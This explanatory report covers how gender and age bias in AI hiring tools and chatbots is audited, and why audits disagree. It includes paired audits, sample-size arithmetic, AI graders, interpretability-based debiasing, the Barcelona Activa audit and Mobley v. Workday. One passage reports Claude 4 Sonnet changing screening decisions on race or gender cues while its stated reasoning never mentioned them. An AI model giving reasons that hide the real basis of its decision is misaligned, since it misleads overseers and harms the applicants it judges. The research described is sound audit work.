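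The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, the bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, the model answered "sad" every time. If the pictures do not help to predict an answer, the most accurate strategy is to always give the more common one.

A language model could exaggerate a gender stereotype. Suppose 60% of the chefs in its training text are men and a prompt gives no clue to a chef's gender. If the model always picks the most probable pronoun, all its chefs will be men. If it picks pronouns in proportion to their probability, about 60% will be men, as in the training text.

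Chatbot output reused as training text can preserve a stereotype by repeating it, but it widens the average age gap between women and men only if the chatbot exaggerates that gap. Suppose people's writing portrays women as two years younger than men on average, and a tenth of the next model's training text comes from a chatbot. If the chatbot also portrays women as two years younger, the average gap in the training text stays at two years. If it portrays them as four years younger, the gap rises to 2.2 years (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4).

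Hiring software could create a shorter loop within one company. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees as examples of success. If the model advances few older applicants, the company will probably have fewer older employees to use as examples next time. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened. The experiment with faces shows that such loops are possible, but it did not involve a chatbot, gender or age.

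### When software narrows a gap

Sharing a model can also reduce inequality. If recruiters at ten companies advance men at a rate 6 percentage points higher than women's, and all ten companies switch to a shared chatbot with a 2-point gap, the average gap narrows, though the same people may now be rejected by all ten.

In a field experiment with an AI assessment tool, described in a CESifo working paper, Avery and co-authors found that evaluators who did not see the AI scores rated women lower than men. Showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. Women were also more likely to finish an application when they expected AI to assess it, apparently because they feared bias from human evaluators. According to the paper, the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to reduce the employer's gender diversity.

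Later decisions can also offset a biased shortlist. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company whose software suggests candidates from a CV database. From April 2023 to July 2025, recruiters looked at the suggestions for 37,070 jobs and could then search for more candidates themselves. The table gives women's selection rate divided by men's at each stage for those jobs.

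| Stage | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions | 0.71 |
| Candidates the recruiter viewed | 0.73 |
| Candidates the recruiter clicked on | 0.78 |
| Candidates the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |

Jobindex's recruiters brought the ratio closer to equality at each stage, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants followed moderate bias. One possible reason is that Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the software's suggestions. The ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they contacted from its list and 0.88 among those they later found through their own searches. The company also hid names, photographs and dates of birth.

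For another 21,695 jobs, recruiters ignored the suggestions and reached a ratio of 0.81. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to use the software, so the two sets of jobs may have differed. The ratios also compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, in every occupation, so part of the gap could reflect which jobs were vacant. The software was not a chatbot. Jobindex also did not retrain it during the study, so the results cannot show whether the recruiters' corrections would have improved its suggestions.

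An advantage at one stage can also hide a disadvantage at another. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models were more likely to hire women but usually proposed lower pay for them. Suppose a model hires 57 of 100 women at $97,000 and 50 of 100 men at $100,000. The women earn more in total, $5.53 million against $5 million, so an employer that looked only at the totals would miss that each woman earns $3,000 less than a man in the same job.

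### The comparison that would settle it

To find out whether a chatbot enlarges an inequality, an employer needs to know what would have happened without it. The employer could randomly assign similar vacancies to recruiters working alone, the chatbot working alone, or recruiters using the chatbot. It would then record interviews, job offers and starting pay for younger and older women and men, and follow their pay for several years. For each outcome:

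change in inequality = gap with the chatbot − gap without it

A positive result larger than chance could explain would mean that the chatbot enlarges the inequality. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) used a related approach in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, comparing AI and human assessments in a field experiment with real applicants. They report that human recruiters showed several cognitive biases that the AI did not.

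Few employers could run a large enough trial alone. Suppose about 20% of applicants get an interview and the chatbot widens the gap between women's and men's interview rates by 2 percentage points. A trial comparing recruiters with and without the chatbot would need about 50,000 applicants, half of them women, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing whether the chatbot affected older women differently would take more applicants.

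Even a large trial at one company could not measure the effect of many employers sharing a model. Researchers would have to assign one shared model to some groups of employers and a variety of models to others, then follow the same applicants across all the employers in each group. To study the effect of training models on earlier models' output, they would need to train successive models with and without that output and compare the gaps after each round.

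## Why do tests of the same chatbots disagree?

In 2026, two audits tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for gender bias and got different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the model called back women and men about equally often. Born and colleagues found that it advised women to aim for lower pay than men. Both results are statistically solid, but the audits had little in common except the model.

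| | Callback audit | Pay audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide who gets a phone interview | Advise a candidate before a negotiation |
| Jobs | Entry-level | Professional |
| Cue to gender | Name | First name and pronouns |
| Form of answer | "Yes" or "no" | A sum in dollars |
| Answers collected | 96,096 | 20,000 |
| Result | No reliable gap | Higher targets for men |

### Which difference could explain the result?

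The callback audit was the larger of the two tests, so a small sample cannot explain why it found no significant gender gap. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 points in women's favour to 0.35 points in men's.

The form of the answer is a more plausible explanation, but a rough calculation suggests that a preference as large as the one in the pay audit would still have shown up. A dollar figure can move by any amount, while a small preference changes a yes-or-no answer only for applicants near the cutoff, and GPT-5.4-mini advanced 81% of applicants. The smallest gap that Born and colleagues found in any model was 0.14 standard deviations. If GPT-5.4-mini's assessments of applicants follow a bell curve, and men average 0.14 standard deviations above women, it would advance about 82.8% of the men and 79.1% of the women. That gap of nearly 4 points is about ten times the upper limit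 of the confidence interval.

The pay audit also used a stronger gender cue, because pronouns confirmed what the names suggested. This may have contributed to the different results, although names alone produced gender gaps in most of the other models in the callback audit.

The most likely explanation is that the audits gave the chatbots different tasks. Whether someone deserves an interview depends on qualifications, which were equal, while advice on what pay to ask for depends partly on what similar people earn. Text about pay contains many lower figures for women. Vendors may also train models more carefully on hiring decisions, where discrimination is a familiar risk, than on negotiation advice. Neither audit tested these explanations.

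Keita and colleagues tested the effect of the question directly by giving each of several older models the same résumés and changing only what they asked for: a salary estimate, a list of ten suitable jobs or a short recommendation. The salary estimates favoured men. The job lists differed little by gender overall, though men were given slightly more managerial titles. The recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, mostly because the models repeated adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés. An auditor who looked only at the job lists would have reported much less bias than one who looked only at the salaries.

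Hiring tests have results more similar to one another than to those of pay tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, also finds an advantage for women in hiring decisions.

### Forcing a choice

A test can create a gap between groups just by limiting which answers the chatbot may give. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that differed only in a section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to pick one résumé, one ethnic group's selection rate was as low as 0.39 times another's, below the US warning level of 0.80. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they scored each résumé individually, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

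When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with a neutral extra section over those that hinted at any ethnic background. Chen and Xiao therefore call the 0.39 figure spurious.

The study did not test gender, but the same problem could affect gender audits that make a model choose between a woman and a man. The results of such audits are still relevant to an employer with one vacancy, whose chatbot has to break ties.

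### A claim and its reverse

The wording of a question can push the result either way. *BiasLab* deals with this by testing each claim together with its mirror image. One claim about age was "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and the reverse claim swapped the two groups. Ten models responded to each claim 30 times in each of 12 languages, with varied introductory instructions. The answers were scored from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and the two averages give an overall lean:

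lean towards older workers = (agreement with pro-older claim − agreement with pro-younger claim) / 2

The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Pro-younger claim | Pro-older claim | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | +0.25 |
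| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Nine models leaned towards older workers, and MiMo V2 Flash showed no reliable lean. The figures suggest that most models endorsed neither the pro-younger claim nor the pro-older one, although *BiasLab* concludes that the models rejected the first more strongly than they endorsed the second. The published overall scores add up only if a positive score on the reverse claim means disagreement, so the table above restores the original signs. On this reading, Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that agreed with the pro-older claim on average.

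An auditor who tested GPT-5.2 with only the pro-younger claim would conclude that it strongly favours older workers, while one who used only the pro-older claim would conclude the opposite. Together, the two tests suggest that the model's answers oppose generalisations about age, especially those that favour the young.

This helps explain how other tests could find a preference for younger people. ChatGPT once advised Blackham to hire people in their twenties, and Bone and colleagues found that post-training made eight of ten models less favourable to older applicants. Their prompts contained a graduation date but no statement about age. A model may have learned to reject an ageist sentence without learning to ignore a date. But the two studies tested different models, so they do not show that any one model both rejects ageist sentences and responds to dates.

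Two audits of the same model could also disagree because their résumés were written differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewriting a résumé without changing the competence it showed reversed a large share of decisions, even by the models that were best at judging competence.

### Names, stated identities and chat histories

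A chatbot can learn a user's gender or age from different cues, and these cues do not all have the same effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The models answered questions on eight subjects, such as salaries, legal rights and medical advice. The study looked for differences by gender, age and ethnicity on each subject, for a total of 24 comparisons per cue.

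| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Chat history from a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated by the user | 20 of 24 |

An audit that used names in the system prompt would therefore have found almost no bias, while one in which users stated their identity would have found it nearly everywhere. For example, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

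Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request to take it into account. Someone who writes "I am 61" before asking about pay presumably thinks their age matters. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking for help with an email, so audits that rely on such statements may overestimate bias in ordinary use.

Chat histories are more realistic, but they differ in more than the user's group. The researchers used five real conversations per group and did not match their subjects. If one group's conversations were about politics and another's about cooking, the subject could have changed the later answers. Real histories made a difference in nine comparisons, and another cue produced the same pattern in only two of them, so no single cue could stand in for the histories.

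*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in nine larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced explicit statements of sex, race or religion with names typical of each group, the average bias score fell by about 40%. They did not test age.

A model can also look fair because it missed a faint hint about the person's group. Every model identified the applicant's background when the hints in Chen and Xiao's résumés were obvious, but the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% when they were faint. An auditor can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the person's group.

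### Why age is harder to test than gender

A researcher can change Margaret to Michael and leave the rest of a résumé alone. No such change exists for age, because a career takes time. Suppose two accountants apply for a job in 2026, one aged 30 and the other 55, and both graduated at 22. For each of them:

years since graduation = years of accounting + years of anything else

The total is 8 years for the younger applicant and 33 for the older one. The researcher has to account for the extra 25 years, and every way of doing so changes something besides age.

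| The older applicant's résumé | What differs besides age |
|---|---|
| 33 years of accounting | 25 more years of relevant experience |
| 8 years of accounting and nothing else | A 25-year gap |
| 25 years in another trade, then 8 of accounting | A career change and additional skills |
| A degree at 47, then 8 years of accounting | A late degree and an unexplained earlier life |

Leaving out all the dates would make the résumés identical, but then the model would have no cue to age.

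Changing only the graduation date, as Bone and colleagues did, can make the older applicant's career look slow and the younger one's implausibly fast, since a new graduate of 22 could have the same past jobs as someone of 58. First names that suggest a generation avoid these problems, but they signal age only weakly.

A better audit would compare the 30-year-old with several imperfect versions of the 55-year-old, some with extra experience, which should help her, and others with a long work gap, which should hurt her. If she does worse even with 25 more years of relevant work, age bias is a likely explanation, though the model might instead be penalizing her as overqualified. If she does worse only with the gap, the gap may be the reason.

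Tests can also disagree because researchers group ages differently. A 50-year-old is in the older group in Bone and colleagues' audit but in the middle group, 35 to 54, in Weeber and colleagues' audit. Comparing only two ages can miss differences at other ages. If a chatbot advances 50% of applicants aged 25, 60% of those aged 40 and 50% of those aged 60, researchers who compare only the youngest and oldest will find no age bias.

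### How many résumés does a combined test need?

Testing for gendered ageism takes far more data than testing for gender bias. In a paired audit, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% threshold is roughly:

pairs = 7.84 × share of pairs with different answers / gap²

The number 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 5%. GPT-5.4-mini gave the woman and the man different answers in 7.1% of pairs. To detect a gap of one percentage point, an auditor would need:

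7.84 × 0.071 / 0.01² ≈ 5,600 pairs, or 11,200 answers

A test of gender and age together needs four versions of each résumé, and looks for a difference between two gaps:

extra penalty for older women = gap between older men and women − gap between younger men and women

Each gap has its own random error, so the auditor needs about twice as many sets of résumés to detect an extra penalty of one point. With four answers per set, that is about 45,000 answers. Detecting an extra penalty of half a point would take four times as many, about 180,000. These figures assume that the two gaps vary independently and that the model's answers vary as much for older applicants as for younger ones.

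An audit with only 100 sets could reliably detect an extra penalty only if it were at least about 11 points. It might therefore find nothing while a larger audit of the same model found an extra penalty of 3 points, even if both calculated their results correctly.

### Repeated runs and many comparisons

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word fragment, but its answers can still vary. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) therefore tests each résumé 20 times at zero temperature.

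*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used the same setting but scored each profile once, so in some pairs the woman and the man may have received different answers by chance rather than because of their names. Chance should not favour either sex on average, but it could exaggerate the number of applicants whose result depended on a name. Sending the identical résumé twice would show how often the answer changes by chance.

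Repeating a question cannot replace testing more résumés. The uncertainty in an average gap, called its standard error, depends on both:

standard error = √((variation between résumés² + variation between runs² / runs) / résumés)

Suppose the gap varies by 15 points between résumés and by 50 points between single runs. With 760 résumés and 20 runs each, the standard error is 0.68 points. Testing 1,520 résumés 10 times each takes the same total of 15,200 runs but lowers the standard error to 0.56 points.

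Audits also differ in how they allow for luck. If 13 unbiased models each have a 5% chance of failing a test, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 13 = 0.0038. Gemma 4 31B's small gap in the callback audit (p = 0.023) would count as bias in a study of that model alone, but not in a study of all 13 that used this correction.

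Results can also depend on how researchers analyse the data. Keita and colleagues calculated the salary gap in 48 ways and found it every time, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on one convenient choice.

### When a model grades the answers

Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but deciding whether a page of advice is biased takes judgment. Researchers increasingly use another language model to decide, and the instructions they give it can change the result.

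Staab and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare answers written for different groups. It rated how biased they were, whether the difference was relevant to the question and whether the answers openly discussed the bias, each from 1 to 5. If the model answered every group, the combined score was:

score = bias × (6 − relevance) / 5 × (6 − acknowledgement) / 5

Suppose a set of answers is rated 4 for bias and 1 for relevance. If the answers never mention the stereotype, acknowledgement is 1 and the score is 4. If they discuss it at length, acknowledgement might be 4 and the score only 1.6, which is below the 1.8 the researchers required to count a question as effective at producing bias. This means a chatbot isn't penalised for explaining a stereotype. But the score could also be too low for answers like those in the interviews by Belotti and colleagues, where Copilot gave a disclaimer and then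 the stereotype.

Checks on AI judges have been fairly reassuring. In a study with 47 people, GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated well with human ratings, and Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings of the answers about sex differed little from GPT-5-mini's. *BiasLab* used GPT-4o mini to classify answers and DeepSeek V3.2 to recheck 600 of them, and the two models agreed on whether an answer supported the claim in 99.0% of cases. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, though, because two models trained on similar text may fail to detect the same stereotype.

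Programming errors can also change results. *BiasLab*'s software initially counted some disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral, which affected 4.92% of all answers. The published figures include the correction.

### Different benchmarks, different verdicts

Two auditors with the same results can disagree about whether a chatbot is biased because they use different benchmarks. Most audits compare women with men, but Weeber and colleagues also compared each group with a user about whom the model knew nothing. In one task, the models judged who was at fault in personal disputes, and their accuracy fell by up to seven points when the prompt contained any cue about the user. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time for an unknown user and 64% of the time for both women and men. An auditor who compares women with men would find equal accuracy, while one who compares each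 group with the unknown user would find that accuracy is six points lower for both.

Auditors must also decide which preferences count as bias. All ten models in *BiasLab* leaned towards the view that applicants with an employment gap perform as well as others. *BiasLab* calls this a preference rather than a bias because there is no agreed standard of fairness for employment gaps. An auditor concerned with women's careers might treat the subject differently, since women are more likely than men to take breaks to care for children.

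### Do artificial tests predict real use?

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) argues that many common tests are "trick tests", contrived to provoke a biased answer and very unlike the way people use chatbots. It compares them with more realistic writing tasks and finds that results on the realistic tasks are largely uncorrelated with one another. If so, a company cannot assume that a chatbot that writes fair references will also write fair job advertisements.

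Some tests are designed to find the worst cases. Staab and colleagues had a model write questions, keep those that produced biased answers and revise them over several rounds. After human checks, they had 407 questions, 145 of them about sex bias. One was a request for an email proposing how to divide a company among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for one founder when that founder was male, and an equal third when the founder was female.

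More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. This is a poor guide to how often bias appears in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that tended to elicit bias and counted a question if any of the nine models gave a biased answer. If each model gave biased answers to just 11% of the questions, independently of the others, about 65% of the questions would still produce at least one biased answer (1 − 0.89^9). A test of typical conversations could find almost no bias in the same models. Vendors can use a search for bad cases to find what to fix, and a sample of typical conversations to estimate how often users encounter bias.

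Artificial tests can also make a chatbot look too fair. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used a simple screening task, where instructions against bias nearly eliminated gender and racial gaps. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of women and Black applicants. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

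Part of the change may come from stricter selection. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants in the simple task and 40% in the realistic one, so more applicants in the realistic task were near the cut-off, where a slight preference can decide the result. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, stricter selection alone would have widened the model's racial gap from 2 points to only about 4. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably had an effect of their own.

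The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and the models answered only "yes" or "no", three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, then returned when the researchers also asked for strict selection. The reasons didn't help reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the cues to race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning.

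### Correcting the model from inside

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internal numbers. They compared the numbers that a model produced for texts about women and men, and used the average difference to find a "gender direction". While the model read a résumé, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

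new numbers = old numbers − (position − midpoint) × gender direction

Suppose texts about women average 4 along this direction and texts about men average 2, so the midpoint is 3. Résumés at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3, and the model could no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The researchers did the same for race.

In the four models whose internal numbers they could change, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method did far less damage than Van Koevering and Field's attempt to steer writing style, perhaps because it moves the numbers to a midpoint rather than pushing them further in one direction. The screening task also required only a short answer, so it would not have revealed much of any harm to the models' writing.

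A company that rents a closed model cannot make this change itself, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks did not test the method on age, where it might have the same problem as the résumés. If a model's "age direction" also represents experience, removing it could make the model worse at recognising what an older applicant has learned.

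## What can be detected in a chatbot already in use, and who must look?

A company that cannot inspect the inner workings of its chatbot can still compare how the chatbot treats different groups. To do that, the company must know users' gender and age, keep the chatbot's answers, and have enough cases to distinguish a pattern from chance. Many companies fail to meet at least one of these requirements, and few laws require them to attempt the comparison.

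### Why a company may miss the bias

A company often does not know its chatbot users' age or gender. A guest who asks a hotel chain's chatbot about a late check-out has no reason to give her age, and a job applicant may leave the question about gender blank.

Partial data can be worse than none, because they can make an unequal result look equal. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and 240 of each do not state their gender. The women who leave it blank do badly, perhaps because many are returning from a career break and expect prejudice. A comparison of only the applicants who stated their gender would omit these women, so it could show equal results even if women did worse overall.

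| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 160 of 1,000 (16.0%) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 0.80 |
| Only those who state their gender | 150 of 760 (19.7%) | 152 of 760 (20.0%) | 0.99 |

The company sees only the second row. The example is extreme, but its share of missing answers is realistic because it matches the employment agency audit described below, where gender was missing from 24% of records.

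User complaints cannot be relied on to reveal bias, because each user sees only one answer, which may look fine. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study, warns that subtle biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user can detect them.

Small companies also have too few cases. Suppose an employer's chatbot treats everyone alike and advances 20% of applicants on average. If 200 women and 200 men apply, the standard error of the gap between them is:

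√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 8 points in either direction. In about one in four such companies, the selection-rate ratio for one sex would fall below 0.80 even if the chatbot had no bias. A real bias of 3 or 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A chatbot keeps changing while it is in use. The vendor may replace the model, and the company's own staff may edit the system prompt or add documents, so an audit from January may not describe the system in use in June. A company can investigate such a change only if it stores the model version, the system prompt and any retrieved passages with each answer.

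Tracing an unequal result from beginning to end takes records from both the vendor and the deploying company. The vendor knows how it trained the model and has the results of its own tests, while the company knows the system prompt it used, who applied and who got the job.

A paired audit avoids several of these problems, because the tester chooses the gender and age cues and can send as many test cases as needed. The hotel chain could run one on its live chatbot, with its own system prompt and documents, and repeat it after every change. But invented cases have the weaknesses of laboratory tests and cannot show what happened to real applicants.

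### Testing real chats by changing the name

OpenAI ran a paired audit using real requests. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers examined how its answers to the same request changed with the name. To protect users' privacy, they had a second language model compare the answers.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Earlier research focused on "third-person" fairness, for example towards candidates a chatbot evaluates. The paper argues that fairness towards users matters because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

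When users asked for a story, ChatGPT tended to give the main character the gender that the user's name suggested. It also used friendlier and simpler language slightly more often with users who had female names. Van Koevering and Field found no significant effect of names on the language of documents GPT-4 wrote, but they used only a few hundred requests. A developer with access to millions of chats can detect much smaller differences.

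The method isolates the effect of the name. It cannot detect a disadvantage caused by women and men phrasing their requests differently, since both versions of each request have the same wording. OpenAI has continued to test fairness towards users, including with GPT-5.6.

A company that uses a chatbot could apply the same method to its own records. It would take a sample of past requests, remove personal details, resend each one under a woman's name and then a man's, and compare the answers. The result would describe the current chatbot, which may have changed since the original users wrote to it.

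### Why names reveal little about age

First names are weak clues to age because many stay in use for generations. Suppose a quarter of a company's female customers are over 60, and Elizabeth is equally common among older and younger women. A customer called Elizabeth then has a 25% chance of being over 60, the same as a female customer whose name is unknown.

A few names are more informative. Suppose 2% of the women over 60 are called Linda, but only 0.2% of the younger ones. The chance that a Linda is over 60 is:

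(0.25 × 0.02) / (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.002) = 0.005 / 0.0065 ≈ 77%

Even then, nearly a quarter of the Lindas would end up in the wrong group. Only 0.65% of the female customers have the name, so the company would learn nothing about the rest. A company that studies chats through users' names can therefore learn something about sexism but little about ageism or about older women in particular.

Dates are a better guide to age. A customer account may contain a date of birth, and a résumé often contains a graduation year. In a US age discrimination case against Google, a judge told the two sides to agree on how to use graduation dates to estimate applicants' ages. These estimates are good enough to compare large groups, although they will be wrong for people who studied late.

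### An audit of a working hiring system

The most detailed evidence on gender and age together in a working system comes from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes this as an audit in which equal totals hid gaps.

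The agency's analysts chose search terms and filters on TalentClue, a recruitment platform, then reviewed the profiles it returned and drew up shortlists for employers. They did not use a chatbot. A chatbot that ranks applicants could do part of the same job, so the same way of measuring can be used on it, but the agency's numbers don't apply to chatbots.

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men:

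selection-rate ratio = 10.4 / 13.3 ≈ 0.78

The paper gives 0.77, slightly less than the value calculated from these rounded rates. Both are below the US warning level of 0.80. The gap was smaller in every younger group.

| Age | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| 16–25 | 0.94 |
| 26–35 | 0.87 |
| 36–45 | 0.93 |
| 46–55 | 0.77 |

Galdón-Clavell says the gap between women and men of the same age widens as candidates get older, but it was smaller at 36–45 than at 26–35. Candidates aged 46–55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so older women did worse than older men but not necessarily worse than younger women.

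Galdón-Clavell treats the warning level of 0.80 as a benchmark, not a legal test, and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. It should not be read as a border between fair and unfair, because a small change can move a result across it. The agency shortlisted 13.3% of the older men, so the ratio would have reached 0.80 if it had shortlisted 10.64% of the older women. Three more women in every thousand would have been enough. The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. The agency passed over 89.6% of the older women and 86.7% of the older men, a ratio of only 1.03, although the gap is the same 2.9 percentage points as for shortlisting.

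A selection-rate ratio also leaves out people who never enter the pool. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the agency's data contain almost none of them, so there is no rate to calculate. They may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of whether they did.

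The results also changed over time. The gap in shortlisting rates between all women and all men fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would by itself have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. If the agency considered similar numbers of women and men each year, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the drop in shortlisting explains only part of the improvement. The cause of the rest is unknown. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have reached a very different conclusion from one who looked only at 2022.

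### Why the gap was smaller at hiring

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply a hiring ratio of about 0.93:

(49.8 / 51.5) / (50.2 / 48.5) ≈ 0.93

The figure covers women of all ages. Differences between age groups were also smaller at hiring than at shortlisting, but the audit does not give a hiring ratio for women aged 46 to 55.

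Employers may have offset part of the gap by choosing shortlisted women more often. Suppose the agency considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men and shortlists 104 of the women and 133 of the men. If employers then hire 20% of the shortlisted women and 16% of the men, about 21 of each get jobs. Employers might do this to correct an imbalance, as Jobindex's recruiters may have done, or because the women had to be better qualified to reach the shortlist. The data contain no skills or work experience, so nobody can check whether the women were better qualified.

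Another possibility is that women got as many jobs as men, but more of them were part-time or lower paid. The ratio at shortlisting was 1.03 for part-time posts and 0.76 for full-time ones. It was 1.01 for jobs paying under €15,000 and 0.79 for those paying €15,000 to €24,000. A count of people hired gives a part-time job the same weight as a full-time one, so it can be nearly equal for women and men even when their pay and hours differ.

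The hiring figures may be incomplete as well, since the agency did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist.

Even the gap at shortlisting need not come from prejudice against women. The agency shortlisted most groups of better-educated candidates at rates about 40% lower than those for secondary-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. In several of those groups, about 60% of the candidates were women. A rule that counts against overqualified people would therefore exclude more women, even if nobody considered their sex. To distinguish such a rule from bias in the software or in the analysts' choices, an auditor would need the search terms, the profiles that the software left out and the reasons for each rejection, none of which the agency recorded.

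### Mobley v. Workday

Missing age data are also an issue in the best-known US lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software and was rejected every time. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, he alleges that the software could work out his age from his graduation year. The software scores and sorts applications and is not a chatbot. No court has found it biased.

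Only a comparison of older and younger applicants, not one person's rejections, could show whether age played a part. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance, about 0.04% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But people who need to apply so often are not average applicants, and with so many applicants, some will be rejected 100 times by luck.

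The age claim is about unequal results, not intent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), lists what the plaintiffs must prove:

1. The software had a significant unequal effect on applicants over 40.
2. A specific practice or selection criterion was responsible.
3. The practice caused the unequal effect.

In that order, dated 16 May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so. At this early stage, Judge Rita Lin asked only whether the applicants had plausibly alleged a common policy, which she took to be the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

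One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone. The court replied that an applicant with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject people on its own.

HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over unequal results. Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal this ruling before the case ended. On 22 June she allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she reasoned that a vendor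 can be directly liable for its own part in hiring decisions, whether or not its customers are liable. By then the plaintiffs had added claims of sex discrimination.

Around the beginning of June, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. A vendor may therefore have tested its product for bias without applicants, or possibly its own customers, seeing the results.

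On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the existing group of older applicants, a step called decertification. If it succeeds, they would have to pursue their claims individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

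- Workday is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions.
- The three features in dispute came from two different companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- There is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others provided do not contain it.

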